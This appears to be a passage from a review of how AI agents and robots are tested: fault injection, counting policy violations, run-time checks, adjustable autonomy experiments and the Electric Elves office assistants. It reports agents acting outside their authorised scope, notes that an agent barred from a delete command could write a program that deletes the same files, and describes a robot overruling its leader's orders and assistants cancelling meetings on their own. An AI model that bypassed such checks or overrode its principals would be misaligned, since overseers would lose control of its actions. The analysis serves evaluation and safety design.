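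Retrying can also be dangerous. If a refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again will pay the customer twice. Counting only finished tasks could make this look like a successful recovery, so the tester needs to check the accounts as well.

The consistency results matter for fault injection. Each agent attempted each task five times. If it succeeded in a share $p$ of the runs, its outcome consistency for that task was $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. When an agent sometimes fails without any fault, one failed run with a fault is weak evidence that the fault caused the failure, so the tester has to run each task many times both with and without the fault.

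Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. Over 24 months of model releases, that score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. This is good evidence that a more capable agent isn't automatically more reliable. The size of the gap is less certain, because they used only one *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each set of tasks, and a different scaffold could give a different result.

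### Counting forbidden actions

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall score, because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent. They recommend treating safety as a hard limit.

The airline agent tests covered four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, missing identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get round the airline's policy. Recent leading models broke these rules markedly less often than older ones. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation, and highly serious violations were rare.

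Their safety score still mixes frequency with severity:

$$\text{safety}=1-P(\text{violation})\times \text{average severity of a violation}$$

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. Suppose that one agent commits a minor violation in 4 percent of tasks, and another exposes a customer's private data in 1 percent. Both score 0.99 because a serious violation counts four times as much as a minor one, and many airlines would choose a much larger ratio. A table with a separate count for each level of severity avoids this problem.

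Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to identify violations, which they list as a limitation. Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the count when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations contain a violation. A judge that misses one violation in ten will find 9. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 990 conversations, it adds about 10 false alarms, and the reported rate is nearly double the true one. Where possible, it is better to define forbidden actions so that a simple program can find them in a log, for example by forbidding any refund larger than the original fare.

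Tests should count attempted and completed forbidden actions separately, because completions depend on both the agent and the check that blocks its attempts. If an agent attempts a forbidden action in 2 percent of jobs and a separate check blocks 95 percent of those attempts, the agent completes a forbidden action in one job in 1,000. If the company switches to a model that makes ten times as many attempts, the figure rises to one in 100, even though the check still blocks 95 percent of them.

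### Proofs and run-time checks

A count of forbidden actions covers only the runs that took place, whereas a proof can cover every possible run. Suppose a robot arm must never move while a door is open. An engineer models the machine with three operating modes, two door positions (open or closed) and two motor settings (on or off), which makes 12 states. A program can check every possible step between states and prove that no sequence of steps leads to the motor running while the door is open.

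The proof is only as reliable as the description it is based on. If the description assumes the door sensor is always right, the arm could still hit somebody when the sensor jams. Fault injection is a good way to test such assumptions because the tester can jam the sensor and see what happens.

Nobody can list the relevant states of a large language model in this way. A *run-time check* compares each action with the rules just before the action takes effect, so the proof only has to cover the check. It stops every forbidden action if all actions pass through it and it recognises all the forbidden ones. Both conditions are hard to meet. For example, an agent that can't use the delete command might write a short program that deletes the same files.

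### Who enforces the rules

Bradshaw and colleagues compare KAoS with two other systems on this point. KAoS enforces its policies from outside the agent. In TRAC, a framework from the research institute SRI International, and in Electric Elves, the project behind the meeting assistants that Scerri and colleagues studied, the agents enforce the rules themselves. The two arrangements protect against different problems:

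| Problem | Agent enforces the rules | Separate software enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is faulty or malicious | Little protection | Good protection, if the agent can't bypass the software |
| Connection to the separate software breaks | Not affected | Either all actions stop or all go ahead unchecked |
| A permitted action leads to a forbidden situation later | Agent can plan to avoid it | A check on single actions will miss it |
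| Agent must do something, such as send a warning | Agent can fit it into its plan | Blocking actions is no help; other software has to send the warning |

The meeting assistants illustrate the third row because they avoided any action that might later leave them with no permitted option. An outside check that looked at one action at a time would have let them reach that point and then blocked every action available to them.

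AI agents have sometimes acted outside their authorised scope, in tests and in ordinary use, so relying on an agent's own restraint is unwise where a mistake would do serious harm. Enforcement from outside the agent seems best for a short list of actions that are easy to recognise and hard to undo. The agent's own planning can handle other restrictions, including rules that depend on context.

The tests should differ too. To test how well an agent enforces rules on itself, the tester can set tasks that are easier to finish by breaking a rule. To test outside enforcement, it makes more sense to replace the agent with a program that tries every forbidden action it can, because a well-behaved agent would seldom trigger the check and the tester would learn very little about how the check performs.

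### Halting and continuing

The easiest way to pass a test of forbidden actions is to do nothing. Suppose that a tester injects 100 faults into a warehouse robot at each of two settings:

| Outcome | Robot halts at every fault | Robot tries to work around faults |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the mission safely | 0 | 85 |
| Halts safely | 100 | 12 |
| Does something dangerous | 0 | 3 |

The first setting is better for safety and the second for survivability. If the tester reported only the dangerous actions, or only the finished missions, nobody would see the conflict. Whether a halt belongs in the middle row depends on the machine. A warehouse robot can usually stand still without harming anyone, but an aircraft that shuts down in the air will crash, so all 100 halts would belong in the bottom row.

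Spacecraft fall somewhere in between. Baker and Phillips propose six levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 0, the spacecraft does nothing on its own except switch to a safe mode when it detects an anomaly. People on the ground then analyse the problem and command every further step. This works if the problem can wait, but contact with a spacecraft can be slow or intermittent, and nobody can go and repair the hardware. At Level 3, the spacecraft may carry out its own plans for dealing with faults without approval from the ground, but it still needs approval for plans that affect the whole mission.

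Tang, Hettler and colleagues (2011) argue in *A Testbed for Real-Time Autonomous Vehicle PHM and Contingency Management Applications* that faults in uncrewed vehicles can become catastrophic if no pilot steps in soon enough. They want onboard software to detect a fault, predict how it will progress and reconfigure the vehicle. The prediction matters because it shows how long the vehicle can safely wait for a person to step in.

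Adjustable autonomy also allows a machine to continue with different permissions. *Inconsistencies Evaluation Mechanisms* describes a mobile robot whose software includes a layer that monitors its internal state. When this layer detects an inconsistency, it can inform the human supervisor, or another part of the software can adjust the robot's autonomy to suit the problem. Similarly, an AI agent whose tools start to fail could switch from making changes itself to proposing them for approval. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works without review.

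Whether a robot's autonomy should rise or fall depends on which part has failed. Zieba and colleagues would lower it when the robot can no longer carry out a task and raise it when the operator is unavailable. These rules conflict if the robot's camera breaks while the operator is away, because the robot is less able to act alone but nobody is there to help. Testers who inject only one fault at a time will miss this conflict.

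### An unanswered question in a minefield

*Dynamic Robot Autonomy* opens with a similar dilemma, in which a robot has worked out how to rescue a failing mission but can't reach its team leader for permission. Bradshaw's group considered a concrete version for KAoS, in which a mine-clearing robot asks its operator about an object it can't confidently identify and gets no answer. Kaa, the component that decides when to change the rules, may let the robot mark the object as a mine on its own authority, or it may extend the wait.

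If the robot marks a harmless object, the people who clear the mines waste time on it, and after many false markers they may start to take markers less seriously. If Kaa extends the wait, the robot does no work and anyone who needs a cleared route has to wait too, perhaps for an answer that never comes. The two options don't include declaring the object harmless, which could kill somebody if it were a mine.

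Some invented numbers help to compare the options. Suppose that a false marker costs 30 minutes of work, that a minute of waiting costs one minute, and that the operator needs another 8 minutes on average and is always right. If $m$ is the probability that the object is a mine, marking it is better when

$$30\,(1-m)<8\quad\Rightarrow\quad m>0.73$$

At a probability of 60 percent, the expected delay from marking the object is 12 minutes, so Kaa should extend the wait. At 90 percent, the expected delay is 3 minutes, so the robot should mark the object.

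The operator's silence may also mean that the radio link has failed. Once the expected wait is longer than 30 minutes, marking is better than waiting, even if it is certain to be a false alarm. A good test would therefore include both a busy operator and a failed link, and check whether the system can tell them apart.

The conflict between survivability and safety is mild here because the robot has a fallback whose likely errors have minor consequences. Designers can often create such a fallback. An aircraft can divert to the nearest suitable airport, and an agent that loses its connection halfway through a database change can restore the earlier version. The fallback also needs testing, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work.

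### Unforeseen faults and clean records

Survivability concerns *unforeseen* failures, but a tester has to think of a fault in order to inject it. Fault injection can still test survivability if one team builds the machine and another chooses the faults in secret, so that the builders don't foresee them. Once the builders have seen the faults and fixed the machine, repeating the test shows only that it survives faults they know about.

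Even a secret list will leave out most combinations of failures. A machine with 20 parts that can fail has 190 possible pairs of failures and 1,140 possible groups of three. Zieba and colleagues cite the safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who hold that nobody can measure resilience, only the potential for it. A tester can look for signs of that potential, such as spare capacity and several ways to do the same job, without knowing which fault will occur.

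Safety tests have a related weakness: dangerous actions are often too rare to appear in them. By the calculation used earlier for drivers, seeing no dangerous actions in 300 independent runs is still compatible with a rate of about 1 percent. Five runs of τ-bench's 26 tasks make 130 conversations. Even if these were independent and contained no violations, the true rate could be 2.3 percent, which would mean 230 violations a day for an airline handling 10,000 conversations a day. Repeated runs of the same task aren't independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

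Small differences between two records are just as unreliable. The warehouse robot did something dangerous three times out of 100 at one setting and never at the other. If both settings were equally dangerous, chance alone would still put all three incidents at the first setting about one time in eight.

The most serious accidents are too rare for testing alone to show that a system is safe enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying continuously. Engineers therefore rely partly on calculation. If each of three flight computers fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

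The calculated failure rate is accurate only if the three computers fail independently. A software error that disables all three once in a million hours would make the real rate about 1,000 times higher. Similarly, AI agents that check each other's work may all overlook the same mistake if they run on the same model. Fault injection can reveal some of these shared weaknesses. For example, a tester can give every agent the same misleading document and count how many notice the problem.

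## Experiments comparing fixed and adjustable autonomy: adaptability and task performance

To find out whether adjustable autonomy gets more work done than a fixed setting, researchers have to run the same job under several arrangements, including at least one in which control can move between person and machine. The game at Delft had no such arrangement. Fault injection doesn't answer the question, because it only shows how a machine responds when something breaks.

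### Assembling a structure with three robots

In a study published in 2006, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared fixed and adjustable autonomy using three robots that fitted beams into the joints of a structure. A crane steadied the joint, a mobile robot docked the beam, and a third robot watched through cameras. With full autonomy, the robots worked alone. In teleoperation, an operator steered them with a 3D mouse and could see the site only through a video feed and a display of depth information. The other two arrangements used *sliding autonomy*, in which control of individual steps can pass between the robots and the operator. In one, the operator did an unrelated task and helped only when the robots requested it. In the other, the operator watched throughout and could also take over without a request.

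The software decided who should do a step by estimating how long the robots and the operator would each need, taking into account the chance of failure. Suppose a robot docks a beam in 30 seconds in 80 percent of its attempts. In the other 20 percent it fails after 20 seconds, and the operator then does the job in 40. Letting the robot try first takes 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (20 + 40) = 36 seconds on average, slightly less than the 40 seconds the operator would need alone. The software also updated its estimates as the operator gained practice.

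Each of two operators completed 12 runs by teleoperation, 16 with sliding autonomy while helping only on request, and 20 with sliding autonomy while watching constantly. The robots did another 24 runs alone. Successful runs averaged 729 seconds for one teleoperator and 911 for the other, compared with between 437 and 492 seconds for every arrangement with some autonomy. The robots alone succeeded in 75 percent of runs and the teleoperators in 96 percent. Success generally rose with the operator's involvement, although one operator did no better than the robots alone when helping only on request. Sliding autonomy kept nearly all of the speed of full autonomy and recovered some of the reliability of teleoperation. Heger and Singh (2006) found the same pattern in a companion paper, *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*.

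The difference in reliability is less certain than the difference in speed. The percentages correspond to six failures in 24 autonomous runs and one in 24 teleoperated runs. If both arrangements were equally reliable, at least six of the seven failures would occur in the autonomous runs by chance about one time in 20.

The average times also leave out failed runs, which makes the less reliable arrangements look better than they are. If a successful run takes $T$ seconds, a share $p$ of runs succeed, and each failure costs $F$ seconds including the time to clear up, then

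$$\text{time per finished assembly}=T+\frac{1-p}{p}\,F$$

An autonomous run takes 450 seconds and a teleoperated one takes 820. Full autonomy is faster on average as long as a failure delays work by less than about 21 minutes. If a dropped beam damages a robot and stops work for a day, teleoperation is much faster. Task performance therefore depends on the time lost to failures, which an experiment leaves out if it reports only successful runs.

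Both operators were project members. The researchers had wanted to use outsiders, but after 14 hours of training the novices still took three times as long as the experts. The results are therefore good evidence of what sliding autonomy can do with two skilled operators, but very weak evidence of what it can do with ordinary ones. The two operators also disagreed about the workload. Teleoperation was rated roughly twice as demanding as sliding autonomy on a standard questionnaire, but one operator found it frustrating to be on call for the robots.

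The adjustment mechanism also had a serious flaw. If the software calculated that the operator was better at a step, the operator could not effectively hand the step back, because the software would repeat the calculation and probably return it. Adjustable autonomy can evidently improve task performance while making one aspect of controllability worse.

### A robot that takes over near the deadline

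*Dynamic Robot Autonomy* reports an experiment in which a robot could put its own decisions ahead of its team leader's orders, whereas the robots at Carnegie Mellon could ask for help but didn't overrule anyone.

Ten students, most of them undergraduates, each played the leader of a team exploring a planet. They had to find boxes in a room and solve the multiplication problems inside, which stood for measurements of rocks. Meanwhile they directed a robot by voice to a place where it could transmit the results to a spacecraft. Each run lasted four minutes and failed if the robot hadn't transmitted the results by then. The robot was simulated, but the students believed it was real and moving around an identical room. A person in another room typed their commands, so that nobody could mistake a speech recognition error for disobedience.

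Every student did three runs with a robot that only followed orders and three with a robot that could act on its own. The second robot calculated each goal's priority by multiplying its importance by its urgency. Obeying the leader had a constant priority of 600, while the priority of transmitting rose by about 3.07 points a second and exceeded that of obeying after roughly 195 seconds. The robot could also start looking for a transmission point after 150 seconds. When it refused an order, it explained why.

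| Average per student | Robot only obeys | Robot may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions in three runs | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Problems attempted | 10.1 | 8.9 |
| Problems completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Problems solved correctly | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Commands given | 79.9 | 54.4 |

The improvement in transmissions is large and statistically significant (p < 0.001), but it follows largely from the experiment's design, since only one of the two robots tracked the time. A simple alarm at 195 seconds might have achieved much of the same gain without any disobedience by the robot.

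The researchers suggest that the students also had more attention to spare for the arithmetic, but the evidence is weak. The improvement in correct answers has a p-value of 0.08 in a one-sided test, which would be about 0.16 in a two-sided test. The evidence that the students attempted fewer problems is about as strong. The drop in commands also doesn't show that directing the robot became easier. If the students had given commands at the usual rate until the robot took over at 150 seconds, and then stopped, they would have given about 50, close to the actual number.

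Nine of the ten students gave the independent robot at least one order that it refused, yet on a scale from 1 to 9 the students rated its disobedience at 4.6, almost the same as the 4.7 they gave the robot that always obeyed. They also rated the independent robot higher as a team member, at 7.0 against 3.5. But this robot disobeyed only to help them, and it told them so. The researchers planned a further test with a robot whose independent decisions harm the team, which would show much more clearly whether people accept a robot's autonomy or only like the good results.

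### How many machines one person can handle

Both experiments involve one person and one team of machines working on a single structure or mission. But much of the economic case for autonomy is that one person can look after several machines with separate jobs. Neglect time and interaction time determine how many. Neglect time is how long a machine can do acceptable work unattended. Interaction time is how long a person needs to understand the machine's situation, decide what it should do and give the instructions.

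*Fan-out* is the number of similar machines that one person can handle effectively. As Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, explain, Olsen and Goodrich proposed to estimate it from neglect time $NT$ and interaction time $IT$:

$$FO=\frac{NT}{IT}+1$$

Suppose a programmer supervises coding agents that can each work for 12 minutes before they need attention, and checking an agent's work and giving it a new task takes 4 minutes. While one agent works, the programmer can attend to three others, so fan-out is 12/4 + 1 = 4.

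This is too optimistic if several agents need attention at the same moment, since some of them will have to wait. A later version of the formula adds the waiting time $WT$ to the interaction time:

$$FO=\frac{NT}{IT+WT}+1$$

If each agent waits two minutes on average, fan-out drops to 12/(4 + 2) + 1 = 3.

More autonomy lengthens the neglect time, but it can lengthen the interaction time too. Ignoring waiting again, suppose the programmer lets each agent work for 20 minutes, and the larger changes now take 8 minutes to review. Fan-out drops from 4 to 3.5, so the programmer can handle fewer agents even though each one needs attention less often.

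### Performance and workload at different levels of autonomy

Fan-out treats performance as either acceptable or unacceptable. *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003) instead measures how a robot's performance changes while a person attends to it and while they don't. The robots explored simulated mazes and looked for goals. At the lower level of autonomy, the operator told a robot what to do at the next junction. At the higher level, the operator placed a marker on the map and the robot planned a route to it.

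Thirteen people took part in the first study. The experimenters made them leave a robot alone for set periods, during which they did arithmetic or controlled another robot. From the results, Crandall and colleagues calculated how a robot's average performance depends on the share of the operator's time that it takes up:

$$\text{attention demand}=\frac{\text{time spent on the robot}}{\text{time spent on it}+\text{time spent away from it}}$$

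More attention helped at first, but beyond a certain share it made performance worse at both levels of autonomy. An operator with nothing else to do can therefore interfere too much. This may be why the first operator at Carnegie Mellon was slower on average when watching constantly than when helping on request, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The second operator may not have had this problem.

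To predict the performance of a team, Crandall and colleagues looked for the best way to divide the operator's time, with the attention demands adding up to no more than 1. An invented example shows why the best level of autonomy can change with the size of the team:

| Share of operator's time per robot | Performance when steered at each junction | Performance when given a destination |
|---|---|---|
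| 25% | 70% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 82% |

An operator with one robot should steer it, because 90 percent is better than 82. With three robots, at most one can have half of the operator's time. Steering then averages about 77 percent, while giving destinations to all three, using 25 percent of the operator's time for each, averages 80 percent and leaves a quarter of that time free.

In the second study, 23 people each controlled three robots in various combinations of the two autonomy levels. Teams with more robots at the higher level generally collected nine goals faster, and the model mostly predicted which combination would do best. It underestimated performance in difficult mazes with robots that needed a lot of attention, where people found ways of coping that its assumptions ruled out. An earlier experiment by the same group, also with three robots per person, had suggested that less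 autonomy improves performance but increases workload. That experiment used a partly different set of controls, including direct steering, so neither result supports a general rule about how much autonomy is best.

### Predicting the performance of a larger team

Crandall and Cummings tested whether results from one person controlling two robots could predict what would happen with eight. Twelve people each controlled teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. They had eight minutes to bring as many objects as possible out of a maze. To pick up each object, they had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for helping a robot identify something with its sensors. Any robot still in the maze at the end was lost.

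The number of objects collected rose with team size and levelled off at six robots. Teams of six or eight also lost significantly more robots than smaller teams, and the operators became worse at choosing which robot needed attention. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team had between four and six robots, depending on how much losing a robot matters compared with collecting an object.

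The original fan-out formula gave answers in this range only when the two times were measured with six or eight robots. With smaller teams, its estimates were too low, mainly because neglect time increased sharply with team size while interaction time hardly changed. People with only two robots kept correcting their routes, which ended the period of neglect early. People with eight didn't have time to do this, and also sent robots deeper into the maze, where each trip took longer. The neglect time measured in this experiment therefore depended on the operator as well as the robot and its task. A company that tests a robot with a supervisor who has too little to do could conclude that the robot needs far more attention than it does.

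Adding waiting time made the estimates more consistent, but they were still too low. A simulation combined models of how the robots performed with and without attention, how operators chose the next robot, and how long the choice took. It predicted the number of objects collected fairly accurately, especially for teams close in size to the one that supplied the data. Extrapolating to eight robots was much less reliable from tests with two than from tests with six. The best predictions for larger teams therefore used measures of interaction, neglect and the division of attention, because no single measure was enough.

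All these experiments treated the robots' tasks as independent. A person supervising agents that edit the same program would also have to resolve conflicts between them, so that person's fan-out could be lower than the formula's estimate.

### Who should change the setting?

In an adaptable system, the person has to notice that a different level of autonomy would be better, choose it and switch. This tends to add to their workload, often when they are busiest. An adaptive system saves them this effort, but it tends to surprise them because it may change its behaviour without their noticing, as the airline pilots' autopilots did.

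Suppose a supervisor's machines need 12 changes of autonomy level an hour. If she makes each change herself in 10 seconds, she spends two minutes an hour. If the machines make the changes (adaptive automation) and she overlooks one in 20, with each oversight taking five minutes to sort out, she loses three minutes an hour. A clearer signal that reduced the oversights to one in 50 would lower the loss to 1.2 minutes, and adaptive automation would then take less of her time. The comparison also depends on how well the supervisor and the machines choose the level, which is harder to quantify.

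In *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 empirical articles, mostly on road vehicles and aerospace, and found mixed evidence. In an experiment by Sauer, Nickel and Wastell (2013), overall performance was better when the machine controlled the level of automation, but people reported less workload, more situational awareness and more trust when they controlled it themselves. Park, Endsley and Padir (2018) found that adaptive automation was better for both performance and workload. In a simulated submarine tracking task, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that neither kind achieved the best performance while keeping people aware of what was happening.

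Saghafian and colleagues conclude that adaptive automation can perform better than the alternatives, depending on the context. They also cite a 2022 article by Calhoun, which concludes that direct comparisons favour adaptable automation for both performance and perceived workload. Their search may have contributed to the disagreement, because they selected articles that use the term "adaptive automation" and acknowledge that they could have missed relevant work. The articles also measure workload in different ways, and people may feel less burdened when they are in charge, even if they do more.

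People who can choose the level of autonomy tend to change it rarely and by as little as possible. If they leave it at one level, they get none of the benefits of adjustment. A machine that adjusts its own level too often, however, disrupts its operator and worsens performance.

A reasonable compromise is for the machine to suggest a change and the person to approve it, or for the machine to make the change and announce it. Sauer and colleagues proposed prompts that suggest a change, triggered by the person's performance or by physiological signs of strain. The planet robot announced its changes, which may partly explain why the students tolerated its independence. However, a prompt interrupts the person at a busy time, and an announcement only works if someone hears it.

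### More automation and worse failures

The benefits of a high level of autonomy may depend on nothing going wrong. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their 2014 meta-analysis of this question. Its main result was that more automation improves performance while the automation works, but makes performance worse when the automation fails. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

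The meta-analysis covers 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counts as more automated if it does more of the same kind of work or also takes over later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a system that recommends a treatment is more automated than one that only diagnoses the patient, other things being equal.

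The researchers summarised each experiment with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if results rise with every increase in automation and −1 if they fall with every increase.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
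| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The evidence for better routine performance is strong (p < 0.001). The loss after a breakdown is also statistically significant, but only in a one-sided test (p = 0.03). The reduction in workload isn't significant, and workload clearly increased in two experiments.

These figures show the direction of the effects but not their size. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers gave two degrees of automation the same rank unless the difference was statistically significant. A gain of half a second and a gain of an hour could produce the same tau. Designers therefore can't use the table to calculate whether more automation is worth it.

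They need the size of the gain, the size of the loss and the rate of failure. Suppose that a higher setting saves two minutes on each normal job and costs an extra 60 minutes whenever the automation fails. If the automation fails in a share $f$ of jobs, the higher setting is worthwhile when

$$2(1-f)>60f\quad\Rightarrow\quad f<3.2\%$$

Adjustable autonomy could improve this trade-off. If a warning lets the operator switch to the lower setting before half of the failures, avoiding the extra 60 minutes each time, the higher setting is worthwhile up to a failure rate of about 6 percent. The pooled figures can't show whether operators would switch in time, because they rank degrees of automation and don't measure the value of switching between them.

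The meta-analysis also suggests that the greatest danger comes when automation starts choosing actions as well as analysing information. In six experiments that examined this change, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A plausible explanation is that people who choose actions themselves have to keep up with what is going on. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is a weak basis for a design rule.

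### A challenge from a nuclear control room

In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) argue that the evidence is weak for complex work. They tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The operators used software that guided them through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, manually or with one of three degrees of automation. In some cases, a valve failed to close.

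More automation didn't significantly reduce the operators' performance when this happened, and their awareness of the situation improved by the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems. They had argued in an earlier exchange that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They therefore prefer to study such systems directly and draw design principles from what they observe, instead of deducing predictions from pooled experiments.

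Wickens and colleagues' best objection is that the automation kept working when the valve failed. The lumberjack effect concerns software that breaks down or gives wrong advice, such as indicating that an open valve is closed. Software that keeps working while the plant develops a fault may well help the operator deal with it, and software that does more may help more.

They also object that the study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare routine gains with losses after a failure. It measured awareness by asking which of the plant's parameters were important, but an operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing what that state is. With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a real loss. The operators also reported feeling more out of touch with more automation, which does fit the lumberjack pattern.

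Most of these objections are convincing, and Jamieson and Skraaning's conclusion is stronger than their experiment can support. The experiment is still useful evidence that expert operators can handle a fault in the plant while using highly automated procedures. The reply also doesn't establish that results from students apply to professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. To settle it, researchers would have to make the procedure software itself fail while experienced crews are using it, and also measure how well the same crews perform when it works.

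### Changing the context midway

The obvious way to test adaptability is to change the context in the middle of a job. As in fault injection, the tester measures how much performance drops and how it recovers, but the test doesn't require a fault. For example, the light may fade, a customer may change an order, or a company may introduce a new refund policy while an agent is handling a complaint.

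Suppose robots move boxes in a warehouse for an hour, and at some point the lights go out. With high autonomy, the robots move 60 boxes an hour in the light and 20 in the dark. With teleoperation, they move 30 an hour in both. With adjustable autonomy, they move 54 an hour in the light, because supervision takes some time. When the lights go out, they move 20 an hour for the six minutes before the operator takes over, and 30 an hour after that.

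| Boxes moved in an hour | Lights stay on | Lights go out after 30 minutes | Lights go out after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed high autonomy | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Fixed teleoperation | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Adjustable autonomy | 54 | 41 | 35 |

An experiment that leaves the lights on would favour fixed high autonomy, and one that turns them off early would favour adjustable autonomy. Both results would be correct, but the timing of the change in lighting has to resemble what the robots will meet in real work.

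The total also doesn't show how well the system adapted. Output with adjustable autonomy falls from 54 to 30 boxes an hour, but most of that fall is due to the darkness, and no available setting could prevent it. Adaptation should be judged against a system that switches to the best setting immediately. By this standard, spending six minutes at 20 boxes an hour instead of 30 loses only one box. This comparison would help a designer decide whether to work on faster switching or on robots that can see in the dark.

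*Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation* (Freedy, De Visser and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment that comes close to such a test. Twelve people supervised a simulated armed ground vehicle in a reconnaissance mission, and could override it when they thought this would save time. Over 15 trials, the experimenters varied how competently the vehicle fired on its own. With the least competent version, missions became faster as people learned to move the vehicle closer to its targets. With the moderately competent version, missions improved virtually not at all, perhaps because its weaknesses were harder to recognise.

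People who started with the least competent version also continued to override the better versions more than others did. If this effect is real, a bad first experience can stop people from raising a machine's autonomy after it improves. But there were six orders for 12 people, so very few people saw each one. Some of the paper's other statistics are doubtful. It reports that competence had a significant effect on mission time at the 5 percent level, with a test value of 3.83, but the degrees of freedom it states require a value above 5.3. The findings are a good reason to test several orders, but they don't establish how operators behave.

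Most studies measure average performance in a stable context, which Saghafian and colleagues consider an important gap. Even in the meta-analysis, which set out to study failures, 16 of the 18 experiments measured routine performance and only nine measured performance after a breakdown. One reason is that a person can do 20 routine jobs in an afternoon, but a change can surprise them only once, because after that they expect another. With 12 participants, an experimenter gets 240 measurements of routine work and 12 of a first surprise. Reliable tests of adaptability therefore need many more participants, or much larger effects, than tests of routine performance.

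The tester should also include runs without any change, to see how often people or machines switch unnecessarily, and runs in which the context changes back. If the lights come back on and the operator keeps steering, the warehouse loses up to 24 boxes an hour. Some changes should call for more autonomy rather than less, such as the operator leaving to deal with another emergency.

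## Deployed systems: what use in the field shows

People who use a system every day for months keep encountering changes that nobody planned, whereas an experimenter can surprise each participant only once. Records of real use can therefore contain failures that no tester thought of and habits that take weeks to form. These records are harder to interpret than experiments because users choose their own tasks and settings, and the organisation that keeps the records often cares about its image.

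### Seven months with the Electric Elves

Ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California used Electric Elves between June and December 2000. Scerri and colleagues developed their transfer-of-control strategies for these office assistants. Each user had an agent called Friday, which ran day and night and could reach them by workstation, phone or handheld computer. Friday decided whether its user would get to a meeting on time, whether they were willing to give a research presentation and what to order for lunch. The system also decided when to close the bidding among possible presenters.

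The first version learned by imitation. Friday asked its user what to do, recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and built a decision tree, which is a chain of questions that ends in an action. It also asked whether it could make such decisions alone in future, and built a second tree from those answers. When the second tree told it to ask, Friday waited indefinitely, and the other people at the meeting waited too. The researchers then gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday decided alone. Early tests had looked promising, but constant use exposed some dramatic failures:

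- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another ran out of time and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

The third failure is the most instructive for people who read logs, because checking one action at a time would not have revealed it. Friday correctly applied a rule it had learned, and each five-minute delay was harmless by itself, but together the delays came to about four hours.

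The researchers replaced the trees with the planning method described earlier, and Friday began to ask before it cancelled a meeting. Scerri and colleagues report that the new agents never repeated any of the four failures. Their typical mistake was to hand over a decision a few minutes earlier than necessary.

Over the seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the Friday agents usually made at least half of these changes without human help. The software settled five of the seven auctions to choose a presenter, and people settled the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. The agents ordered so many lunches that the owner of a local sandwich shop talked of marketing to computers. People also rarely sent emails about delays any more.

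Scerri and colleagues take the mixture of automatic and manual delays as a sign that autonomy has to be adjustable. That may be right, but the counts don't show why people moved meetings themselves. Some may have been correcting Friday, while others may have acted before it did. The new agents' record has no serious failures, but it is short. If they handled all 700 meetings, and the meetings were independent, the rate of serious failures could still be about 0.4 percent, or one every two to three months for this group. Nobody published how many decisions the first version made, so there is no earlier rate to compare it with.

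Users adapted too, and some began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late and delayed the meeting. A log would show few needless delays, but partly because people were working around the agent. Users also felt they had less privacy because the system posted their location on a web page. A task performance score would miss this loss unless evaluators included it.

Logs can also be used to try out a different rule. The researchers noticed that auctions were much alike, so they replaced the auction-planning software with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then decided. On the logs of three auctions, the old and new versions closed the bidding within hours of each other. The test works because people probably bid at the same times whichever rule closes the auction. A replay of the meetings would be much less trustworthy, because a different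 delay would have changed when people arrived.

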